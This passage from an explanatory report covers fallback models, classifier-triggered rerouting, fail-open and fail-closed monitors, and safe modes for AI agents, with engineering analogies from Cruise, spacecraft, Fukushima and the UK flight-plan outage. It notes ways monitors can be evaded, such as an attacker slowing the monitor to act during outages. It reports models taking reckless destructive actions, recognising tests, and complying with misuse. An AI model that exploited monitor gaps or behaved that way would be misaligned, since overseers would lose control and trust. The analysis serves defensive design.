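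This argument has some merit, since a notice does show where the boundary lies. But hiding the fallback stops users from reporting false alarms, which Anthropic relies on to narrow its classifiers. It also makes outside testing unreliable, because testers can't tell whether a bad answer reflects the model's full ability or a restriction. Only 0.03% of requests were affected, but no user could be sure that theirs wasn't one of them.

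The false alarms became more frequent before they declined. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly stay with Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. The drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that, in its checks, the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content.

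The next version, Fable 5.1, followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises Claude Code users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from a policy change rather than a better classifier, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic had commercial reasons to reduce interventions quickly. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

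Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how the fallback models now have fallbacks of their own.

| Model in use | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
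| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Blocked |

Anthropic chooses the fallback model based on the subject of the request. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities but came close at finding them, which may be why cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic judges Opus 5 much less dangerous than Fable in biology, so Opus 5 can take biology requests.

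### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI was rerouting requests in a similar way before Fable 5 came out. In Codex, its coding agent, classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes as "less cyber-capable". The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Notices about rerouting appeared first in a test version of Codex's command-line tool, with other apps due to follow within days. Some users could therefore have initially got the weaker model without being told, although the API logs did show which model was used.

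The switch could also apply to a whole account. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, repeated flags sent every request from the account to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. Vaughan also points to dozens of false alarms that developers had reported. Switching the account makes sense if the person is the risk, but if the switch is a mistake, the user loses the stronger model for all their work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

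OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, may instead slow, pause or stop flagged work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT and Codex users may get a chance to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API stops.

### Less capable or better behaved

A fallback model can deserve trust because it is unable to cause much harm or because it is less inclined to cause it.

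Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on the fallback model being weaker. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and Anthropic justifies the biology fallback by saying that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable can. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-5.2 as "less cyber-capable". Anthropic can't have chosen Opus 4.8 for better behaviour, because its tests found similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

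Sha's provably correct bubble sort is an example of the second reason, because it would be a better fallback if it were faster. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a language model, so developers must infer its behaviour from tests. Research on control protocols combines the two reasons, since a "trusted" model there is usually one too limited to work against its developers without their noticing.

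The distinction matters most when the weaker model is itself capable. Suppose a share t of harmful requests triggers the fallback. The main model would complete a harmful request with probability a, and the fallback with probability b. The share of harmful requests that succeed is then

(1 − t) × a + t × b

With t = 0.9, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, that is 17%. If the company later adopts a stronger fallback with b = 0.6, it rises to 62%, and even a perfect trigger would lower it only to 60%. Refusing outright (b = 0) would leave 8% with the original trigger. Using the first fallback instead of refusing therefore adds 9 percentage points, but it gives everyone else an answer.

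A case from June 2026 shows how b can be high for some tasks. The US government had restricted access to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards. When Anthropic reviewed the report, it found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found this reassuring, since Fable had provided nothing that people couldn't get elsewhere. That is a fair point about how much harm the incident did, but it also means that sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would have withheld very little. Falling back to a weaker model protects against things that only the stronger model can do, so its value depends on the capability gap between the two.

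A fallback chosen for being weaker has to be weaker in the subject at hand, and a model's general ranking is a poor guide to that. In Anthropic's September comparison, Opus 5 scored 1,824 on GDPval, a test of professional knowledge work, and Fable 5 scored 1,723. Fable's safeguards were on during these tests and probably lowered some of its scores, but Opus 5 is clearly not a weak model. The case for using it as the biology fallback is that it is judged less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. A company that picks its fallback by price or overall score could miss such a difference.

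The gap also changes over time. If a company always falls back to its second-best model, the fallback gets stronger with every release. Anthropic has dealt with this by putting classifiers on the Opus models too and by keeping Opus 4.8 in service for cybersecurity. Keeping an old model works as long as the company is willing to run and maintain it and the model is too weak to do serious damage. With better tools or more computing time, it may do more than it did in its original tests.

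Falling back to a weaker model doesn't help much if the danger comes from how the main model behaves. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its behaviour is roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. So if Mythos 5 starts deleting things it shouldn't during a coding task, handing the task to Opus 4.8 may just give it to a less capable model that behaves similarly. A fallback for this kind of failure needs either evidence that it behaves better or fewer permissions.

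Evidence about behaviour is harder to get than evidence about ability. Developers can check whether a model can do a task by giving it the task, though they may fail to bring out its full ability. But to find out how it behaves when nobody is checking, they need a test that it doesn't recognise as one, and Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, not always expressed in words. Differences in behaviour between models can also be small. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and went along with misuse somewhat more readily. Biology requests that fall back from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 therefore reach a model that is less capable in the relevant way and slightly better behaved, but the difference in behaviour is too small to rely on much.

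### Choosing a model for each request

Anthropic decides in advance which model gets the flagged requests. A more ambitious design keeps a pool of models and sends each request to whichever looks safest for it. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined whether such safety routers do better than sending everything to one well-chosen model, and found that the answer depends heavily on how the researcher chooses that model.

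Their main data were published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories, from a benchmark called HELM Safety. A model's harm rate is the share of requests to which it gave a response that at least one of two AI judges rated harmful. One way to choose the single model is in hindsight, by taking the one with the lowest harm rate on the test requests themselves. A company can't do that, because it doesn't have tomorrow's results. It can only take the model that did best on earlier requests. The advantage that hindsight gives is

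(harm rate of the model chosen on earlier requests) − (harm rate of the model chosen in hindsight)

with both rates measured on the test requests. It can't be negative.

When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, this difference was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the size of the pool. When they held out whole categories, so that the test requests were of a kind absent from the earlier ones, it was 4.5 to 11.3 points. A random split puts much the same mix of requests in both halves, so the model that looks best on one half is nearly the best on the other, but a model that is best on six categories may do badly on the seventh.

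A closely related run with held-out categories gave these harm rates:

| Models in the pool | Best single model in hindsight | Single model chosen on earlier requests | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The last row shows zero because Bhatti and Vaddina made the hindsight choice separately for each held-out group, and one of the 44 models always had a clean record on that group. It doesn't mean that one model was harmless across all the groups. The router looks bad compared with the hindsight choice, but slightly better than the single-model result a company could actually achieve.

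Even that small gain had little to do with matching models to requests. The router gives each model i a score for a request x,

s_i(x) = λ × p_i(x) + (1 − λ) × p̄_i

and picks the model with the lowest one. Here p_i(x) is the predicted chance that the model will respond harmfully to this request, and p̄_i is the average of that prediction over all requests. If λ is 1, the router judges each request individually. If λ is 0, it ignores the request and always picks the same model. Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on the earlier requests, and the result was almost always 0. With two models in the pool, picking one fixed model by its average predicted harm accounted for 98.2% of the router's mean gain, and with larger pools it accounted for all of it.

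The router stopped choosing a model for each request because its harm predictions didn't carry over to new categories. Under random splits, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.86, and the router beat even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points on average. With whole categories held out, the AUROC fell to 0.65. To match the single model chosen on earlier requests, a router with λ = 1 would have needed an AUROC of about 0.68 with 44 models and 0.79 with two. Routing therefore worked when new requests resembled old ones, but a company needs a safety fallback more when they don't.

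The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Copyright requests made up 100 of the 393 requests, and removing them cut the difference between the two kinds of split from about 4.1 points to 1.1 for a pool of two models. With all 44 models and held-out categories, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points when either judge's verdict counted, but only 1.2 when only the GPT judge's did. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance.

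For Fable 5, the single-model alternative would be to give everyone Opus 4.8. That would probably be about as safe, but the 95% of sessions without a flag would lose the stronger model. Anthropic's fallback is mainly a way of releasing more capability at a tolerable risk, and *False Floors* doesn't measure that benefit. The paper's results are more relevant to a company that adds a router to reduce harm. Such a company should first pick the single model that did best on last month's requests, run both on a category of requests that neither has seen, and check whether the router does better. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, since the model with the lowest harm rate of the 44 refused those at 1.62 times the median rate.

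Bhatti and Vaddina also simulated systems that pass some cases to a fallback model. Harm under attack rose or fell depending on the fallback model's own weaknesses. They found no published evaluation of switching models partway through a task under attack, although Anthropic's fallback can switch models when a classifier fires in the middle of a long task.

### Switching because a model is unavailable

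Systems also switch models when the usual one is overloaded, down or withdrawn, regardless of the request. This happened on a large scale in June, when Anthropic suspended everyone's access to Fable 5 because US export controls barred foreign nationals from using it and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Conversations in progress ended with an error message, new ones started on a different Claude model, and developers had to update their software, according to Asma in *Anthropic shuts down its newest AI models after surprise government action*.

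Neither reason for trusting a fallback applies automatically here, because the replacement takes over simply because it is available. Anthropic tests its Claude models separately before release, but those tests don't cover the instructions, permissions and thresholds that a developer has built around the original model. The replacement may also escalate at a very different level of risk, as GPT-5-nano did compared with GPT-5-mini. Switching to another company's model also changes the built-in refusals and outside classifiers.

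In the HELM results, a model picked at random from the 44 responded harmfully to about 34% of the requests, compared with 11% for the model chosen for its performance on earlier requests. An outage that replaced the chosen model with an arbitrary one would therefore roughly triple the harm rate. A sensible company would pick its substitute from a narrower pool, so the real rate should be lower, but the company won't know it without running the same safety tests on the substitute as on the original.

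Combining the two kinds of switch can also send a flagged request back to the model it was diverted from. If a classifier has sent a biology request to Opus 5 and Opus 5 is overloaded, an ordinary failover rule would reroute it to any Claude model with spare capacity, possibly Fable 5, which should not answer it. Anthropic's API avoids this by leaving the request refused when the designated fallback is unavailable. A developer who writes the switching code has to build in the same exception and keep the flag with the conversation, so that later messages don't return to the stronger model once the outage is over.

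The logs need to show which model answered. Bricken and colleagues warn that usage figures based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback has answered. If a company attributes Opus's answers to Fable, it can't work out how often the fallback ran, how well it did, or which model gave a harmful answer.

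## Stopping, refusing and other safe modes

If no suitable model can take over a request, a system can still refuse it. Other safe modes include stopping, pausing, carrying on with fewer permissions and undoing the work so far. These modes are attractive because they don't need a second system that can do the job. But a system that stops leaves everything around it as it was at that moment, which may be a bad state.

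### Choosing a safe mode

To choose a safe mode, a designer can list the states the system could reach, work out what harm or loss each would cause if it lasted an hour or a day, and check that the system can still reach each one when the main part is broken.

The harm a safe mode causes depends on how long it lasts. An agent that pauses while it has a database table locked may delay a few requests in the first minute and take down the whole website within the hour. The duration to plan for is the time until somebody notices and repairs the fault, which may be much longer on a Saturday night than during a test.

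The driverless-car company Cruise (2024) released investigation reports that include a good example of such a list. Cruise sorted malfunctions into five degraded states:

| State | Malfunction | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless hidden fault | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns to base |
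| 3 | Fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually under a secondary system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A self-driving car attempts less as more of its systems fail. Pulling over leaves it in a safer place than stopping in its lane, but it can only pull over if it can still see, steer and locate the kerb. An AI agent's best safe modes also depend on parts that still work. Undoing its own work requires a working agent, and probably a working monitor too. The agent therefore also needs a cruder option, such as a separate program that cuts off its access.

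Whether a system can reach its safe mode may depend on what it does when its monitor sends no signal. A crashed monitor can't send a "stop" message, but if the agent needs a fresh "yes" from the monitor before each action, the crash stops the agent automatically. A train's dead man's handle works the same way, applying the brakes when the driver lets go.

### When the monitor doesn't answer

A monitor for an AI agent will sometimes time out or go offline, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the agent's actions then go ahead (fail open) or are blocked (fail closed). Current products make different choices.

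Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents, fails open by default. A company can connect an outside threat detector, and the agent sends it every proposed tool use, along with the recent conversation. If the detector doesn't respond within one second, the tool runs, according to Microsoft's documentation, though administrators can choose to block the request instead.

Azure OpenAI also failed open, according to an October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*. If the filter for harmful content was down or too slow, the request completed without it. The response had the usual success code, and the only sign of trouble was an error message in an extra field. A developer whose program ignored that field could have run without a filter for weeks without knowing. Anyone who chooses to fail open should at least count the unchecked cases and set an alarm on the count.

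According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, Claude Code fails closed and ends the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server. Failing closed can turn a trivial fault into a stoppage. In older versions, if the user's login token expired, Claude Code denied every action that needed checking until the token was refreshed. It now refreshes the token itself and tries again. In August 2023, the UK's main and backup flight-plan systems both shut down as designed, which disrupted flights across the country.

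The case for each depends on what the monitor would have prevented. Let q be the share of actions during an outage that are dangerous and that the monitor would have blocked, H the average harm from one of them, and B the cost of holding up an action. Failing closed is better when

q × H > B

Suppose q is one in 10,000. For a coding agent that could do $100,000 of damage, letting an action through costs $10 on average, so holding it up is worthwhile if the delay costs $2. For a customer-service chatbot whose worst answers cost the company $100, letting a reply through costs one cent on average. The chatbot should fail open if a missing reply costs 20 cents in lost business.

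q should be the rate during outages, which may be much higher than the usual rate. An attacker who can slow the monitor down can time their actions for an outage, so q could be close to 1. Even without an attacker, a session can be too long for the monitor to read, and a long session gives the agent more time to go wrong. Both are reasons to fail closed more often than the usual rate would justify.

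B also changes, because a team can tolerate a five-minute stoppage more easily than a day-long one. If the monitor blocks everything for too long, people will look for a way to turn it off. Anthropic's guide suggests switching out of auto mode and approving actions by hand. That is reasonable if the user reads the prompts, but it means a long enough outage replaces the safe mode with a human fallback, whether or not anyone planned for one.

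A system doesn't have to treat all actions alike. In Claude Code, reading files and making most edits in the project folder don't need the classifier, so the agent can continue with those during an outage, though Anthropic advises users to stick to read-only work until the classifier returns. Claude Code also fails open in one case, according to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes. If the classifier can't review the finished work of a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, the main agent still gets the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This seems sensible, since the main agent can check a report again later but may not be able to undo an action.

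When an action doesn't run, the agent also needs the reason. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. An agent that confuses the two may give up a good plan after a timeout or keep trying something dangerous after a denial.

Refusing a single action is much milder than stopping the whole run. In OpenAI's own use of Codex, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Codex stops the run only after repeated denials. However, if the agent doesn't find an acceptable solution, a refusal can leave the job half done, because it doesn't undo the agent's earlier steps.

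### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the accident for Cruise from the car's own data. The car was travelling at about 19 mph and began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before the impact, too late to slow down much. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. After the collision, however, the car used the wrong safe mode.

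After an impact, the car's software estimated where the car had been hit and how severely, then chose a manoeuvre to match. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side collision, which the software ranked as less severe, it would make an "outermost lane stop", moving out of traffic if it could.

The software estimated the location of the impact from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the laser sensors, which detected only her raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and the software recorded a side collision.

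A second error removed another chance for the car to stay put. It was already in the outermost lane, so even the manoeuvre it had selected didn't require it to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car didn't classify the spot as a place to stop.

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
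| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 seconds | Traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 seconds | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state, which triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to its final stop |

The car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't track them. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

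Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault, and the car wasn't in a degraded state before the crash. The list of safe modes was reasonable and included the right one. The weak point was the step that chose between them, because it relied on the same picture of the surroundings that had just proved wrong. The signal that finally stopped the car came from the wheels and didn't depend on that picture. That signal wasn't meant to detect a person under the car, and it fired only after four seconds of dragging.

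The choice could instead have taken into account how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that someone is under or against the car, c_d the cost of driving on in that case, and c_b the cost of blocking the lane. The car should stay put whenever

p > c_b / c_d

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay put unless it is at least 99.99% sure that moving wouldn't drag anyone. It could hardly be that sure just after hitting something that wasn't a vehicle. Staying put isn't always right, because blocking the road is much worse on a railway crossing, or when a whole fleet stops at once, as Waymo's cars did during a power cut in San Francisco.

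California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because regulators said the company hadn't told them about the second movement. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said the car would have stayed still with the update.

This single accident can't show how often safe modes go wrong, but an AI agent could make the same kind of mistake. For example, an agent might mistake a live database for a test one and change it. If the system relies on the agent's own account to choose a safe mode, it will pick one that suits a test database. Checking the database server for open connections and changes would be a better basis for the choice.

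### Why stopping suits a spacecraft

Spacecraft have a much better record with safe modes. In safe mode, a spacecraft switches off whatever it doesn't need, turns so that it gains more power than it uses, keeps its temperature stable and waits for instructions from the ground. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) analysed 240 safe-mode events on 21 spacecraft, using a database compiled by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

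In the statistical curves fitted to the data, a spacecraft goes 245 days on average between safe-mode events and takes about 56 hours to recover, so it spends about 1% of its time in safe mode. The chance of recovering within three days is 72% to 75%, depending on the curve. The curve that best fits the recovery times splits the events into two groups. Recovery takes two days on average for about 95% of events and about nine days for the other 5%. Someone who budgets only for the average recovery would be unprepared for the second group.

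A spacecraft can usually wait safely because it keeps coasting along its path with the engine off, has no traffic around it and carries no passengers. It also has a team on the ground to restore it to normal operation. Stopping in a lane is riskier for a car because other vehicles are behind it and someone may be underneath it.

Waiting is more harmful for spacecraft with electric engines, which may have to thrust for weeks or months at a time. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year mission to Mars with such a spacecraft and ground contact every three days. To cover 99.7% of the simulated missions, planners would have to allow for 82 to 85 days out of action, nearly 4% of the mission. A day without thrust can also delay arrival by more than a day.

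The US Air Force Safety Center advises that a spacecraft in safe mode should never switch off its command receivers, because ground controllers can't fix a vehicle that can't receive commands. The spacecraft should then do nothing until it gets orders. The centre admits that waiting for orders can be controversial, since many satellites have sophisticated recovery software and some can diagnose and fix minor problems themselves. An AI agent's safe mode should likewise keep open the route an engineer uses to make repairs, because a safe mode that locks every account, including the engineer's, is hard to leave.

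Some spacecraft have run into serious trouble in safe mode. According to a list on doc.surf, Mars Global Surveyor was at the wrong angle to the Sun after it entered safe mode in 2006, and its batteries overheated and failed. The solar observatory SOHO took four months to return to normal operation in 1998. The average recovery time of 56 hours can't include spacecraft that never recovered.

An AI agent, like a spacecraft, can usually stop safely when nobody else is using what it works on. If it is writing code on a separate copy of a project, it can stop for a week and the copy will be unchanged. Stopping is riskier, as it is for a car in traffic, when the agent works on a live system that other people and programs keep changing.

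### An agent halted halfway through a database migration

A database migration changes how a database is organised and moves the existing data to fit. Suppose an agent at an online shop is copying ten million customers' addresses from an old table to a new one, in batches, and its monitor goes offline after six million. Customers change 1,000 addresses an hour, and the website still saves these changes to the old table. About 600 of them are to addresses the agent has already copied, so the new table becomes more out of date every hour.

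| Safe mode | After an hour | After a day | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | About 600 outdated copies | About 14,000 outdated copies | Nothing |
| Finish | Migration done or nearly done | Migration done | An agent working without its monitor, or a script approved in advance |
| Roll back | Old arrangement restored, if the undo works | The same, with the migration still to do | A tested undo script and permission to run it |
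| Make the database read-only | No new outdated copies, but no new orders | A day's orders lost | Administrator access separate from the agent's |

Halting does little harm as long as the website still reads from the old table, because nothing is using the outdated copies yet. If the website has already switched to the new table, four million customers appear to have no address, and halting is the worst of the listed options. A halted agent may also leave a lock on the table, which blocks everyone else until the database or an administrator releases it.

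Finishing the migration makes sense if the monitor only went offline and a person had already approved the remaining steps as a fixed script, which an ordinary program can then run without the agent. If the monitor stopped the migration because it found something wrong, finishing would complete the damage. As in the Cruise accident, the right safe mode depends on why the system stopped, so the trigger should pass on that reason.

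Rolling back is safest if the whole migration is a single transaction, a group of changes that the database either makes together or not at all. If the agent's connection drops, the database undoes the changes automatically. But large migrations usually run as many separate transactions, and some databases, including MySQL, can't undo most changes to a table's structure this way. Undoing them then requires a script that makes further changes to a live database while the monitor that should review it is offline. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier blocks production migrations by default, and a user's approval normally covers only the action it names. Approval to migrate may therefore not cover undoing the migration, and a system that fails closed could block the rollback.

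A read-only mode can apply to the agent alone or to the whole database. Restricting the agent to reading causes almost no disruption and lets it work out which batches it completed, but customers keep changing the old table. Making the whole database read-only stops those changes too, but the shop can't take orders. That is worth doing for an hour if the website is mixing old and new data and every order makes the problem harder to fix.

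Restarting a job can repeat work that was already done. Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't rerun a response that failed after the agent had begun calling tools, because the same calls could run twice. Copying an address twice does no harm, but a batch that adds 100 loyalty points to each account would add 200 if it ran twice. Each batch should therefore save its changes and a record of its completion in the same transaction, so that whoever resumes the job can skip completed batches.

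Operators should settle most of this before the migration starts. If the agent only adds to the new table, and the old one stays in use until someone has checked the copy, halting after any batch is safe and doesn't depend on the agent or the monitor. The remaining dangerous steps are switching the website to the new table and deleting the old one. The agent shouldn't begin either step without a working monitor and a person on hand, and the deletion can wait for weeks.

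## Checking that backup and primary do not fail together

A second monitor, a substitute model or a rollback script helps only if it still works after the primary defence has failed. Two generators give little protection if one circuit powers both fuel pumps, because a fault in that circuit stops both generators. Such a common-cause failure is easy to overlook, since each generator passes its own test while the circuit works.

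### The beta-factor model

In the beta-factor model, a component fails with probability q, and a share β of those failures comes from causes that strike every copy at once. The remaining failures are independent. Two copies then fail together with probability

((1 − β) × q)² + β × q

Suppose each copy fails on 5% of demands and β is 10%. Both copies then fail together on about 0.7% of demands, about 0.2% from separate causes and 0.5% from shared causes.

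| Copies | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

Adding more copies hardly helps, because the joint failure rate can't fall below β × q, which is 0.5% here. Reducing β helps more. With β at 2%, two copies fail together 0.34% of the time, which is less often than three copies do with β at 10%.

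In this model, once the primary has failed, an identical backup fails about 14% of the time rather than 5%. Even if both copies almost never failed, that rate would still be about 10%, because β is the share of the primary's failures whose cause also makes the backup fail.

Real causes aren't always all-or-nothing. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains that most plant operators have moved to a more detailed model, though the beta factor remains useful when data are scarce. For three copies, the newer model adds a number γ, the chance that a cause shared by two copies also reaches the third. All three then fail with probability

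((1 − β)q)³ + (3/2) × (1 − β)q × β(1 − γ)q + βγq

With γ at 50%, the earlier example gives 0.28% instead of 0.51%, so a third copy is worth having if many of the shared causes would not make it fail.

Nuclear engineers estimate these numbers from decades of operating records. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003) reviews 20 years of shared failures of US emergency generators. AI monitors have no such record, so their developers have to count shared failures in tests and look for shared causes.

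According to the NRC's handbook, components can fail together because they share hardware, design, maintenance, operation or environment, and buying from a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean getting a different design. Even different designs can share a part. In 1998, for example, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps that supply water to the steam generators at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee.

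Separating the backup from the primary seems to help even when they use similar equipment. In a preliminary NRC review of 341 common-cause failures, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Running the same monitor in two data centres similarly protects against local faults such as a power cut, but not against the monitor misreading a command.

### Fukushima

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the shared cause was a flood. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). The tsunami began to arrive 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, batteries and the panels that distribute power. Five of the six reactor units lost their AC power within five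 minutes.

One generator at Unit 6 kept running because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood level. By the next morning, workers had connected it to Unit 5 as well. Extra generators at the same height as the others would have flooded too, no matter how many there were.

The flood also undermined the plans for coping without power. Unit 1 had a separate cooling system called an isolation condenser, but its control logic shut it down when the power failed. The operators, whose instruments were dead, at first assumed it was still running. Their emergency manuals relied on those instruments and the control panel. TEPCO, the plant's owner, admitted in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2011) that almost all the equipment it had counted on in an accident had stopped working.

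A cloud outage has far smaller consequences, but it can spread in the same way, stopping the monitor, the backup monitor and even the dashboard that would show that the monitor is down. The equivalent of Unit 6's generator might be a short script, running at another provider, that can cut off the agent's access. Fukushima is also a warning against relying on one good performance. The generators worked when the earthquake cut the power, but that was no evidence of how they would do in a flood.

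### The UK air traffic failure

Unlike Fukushima's generators, the primary and backup computers in the UK's flight-plan system were well separated. Each had its own power supply and data feed, and they stood in different rooms. Yet on 28 August 2023, both shut down within about 20 seconds (Civil Aviation Authority, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*, 2024).

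The system takes each flight plan, picks out the part of the route that crosses UK airspace and passes it to controllers. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's original plan included a waypoint coded DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Eurocontrol, which distributes plans to European countries, had added more waypoints, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.

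The software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for its exit point. It rejected two candidates that weren't in the original plan and accepted a third, DVL, that was. But the DVL in the original plan was in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace long before it arrived. The primary computer treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself to keep them from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too.

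Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. The failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. The manual system kept flights safe because it didn't depend on the faulty software, but it handled far too few plans to keep them on time.

β was probably close to zero for a power cut in one equipment room, but it was 100% for this software fault. A single value of β for a backup can hide such a difference, so β is worth estimating separately for each type of cause. According to NATS (2023), the company that runs the service, the system had processed more than 15 million plans over five years without meeting this problem. That record is good evidence that the primary rarely failed, but it is no evidence of what the backup would do when a plan made the primary's software fail.

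The failure lasted so long partly because the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. They removed the plan only after four hours, with help from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. The manufacturer agreed that, in hindsight, the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary.

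Setting one plan aside was hard because later messages may amend an earlier plan, so losing one can corrupt others, and the software couldn't detect whether the fault was in one plan or many. Isolating a single input is usually easier with a monitor for AI agents, because it can hold one session while the others continue. If a transcript crashes the monitor, the system should therefore keep that transcript away from identical copies of the monitor and send it to a person. Failover makes more sense when many unrelated sessions fail within a few minutes, since that points to a fault in the machine.

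### Separately written programs

The UK backup would have kept working only if it had run different software that handled the flight plan correctly. NATS had asked for the ability to deal with duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed this requirement when writing the code. A second team might or might not have made the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million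 random cases. For each case, they compared a program's 241 outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

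Programs from different universities shared failures too, and their general reliability was a poor guide to which would make a good backup. Suppose the primary is Virginia's program 8, which failed on 323 cases. Four of the Irvine programs would have done as follows as its fallback:

| Backup | Failures in a million cases | Failures shared with program 8 | Failure rate when program 8 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
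| Program 20 | 936 | 323 | 100% |
| Program 23 | 80 | 71 | 22% |
| Program 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 11% |
| Program 24 | 260 | 0 | 0% |

Program 20 was right on 99.9% of all cases but would have been useless as a backup here. Program 22 would have been a better backup than program 23, even though it was the least reliable of the 27 programs and failed more than 100 times as often as program 23.

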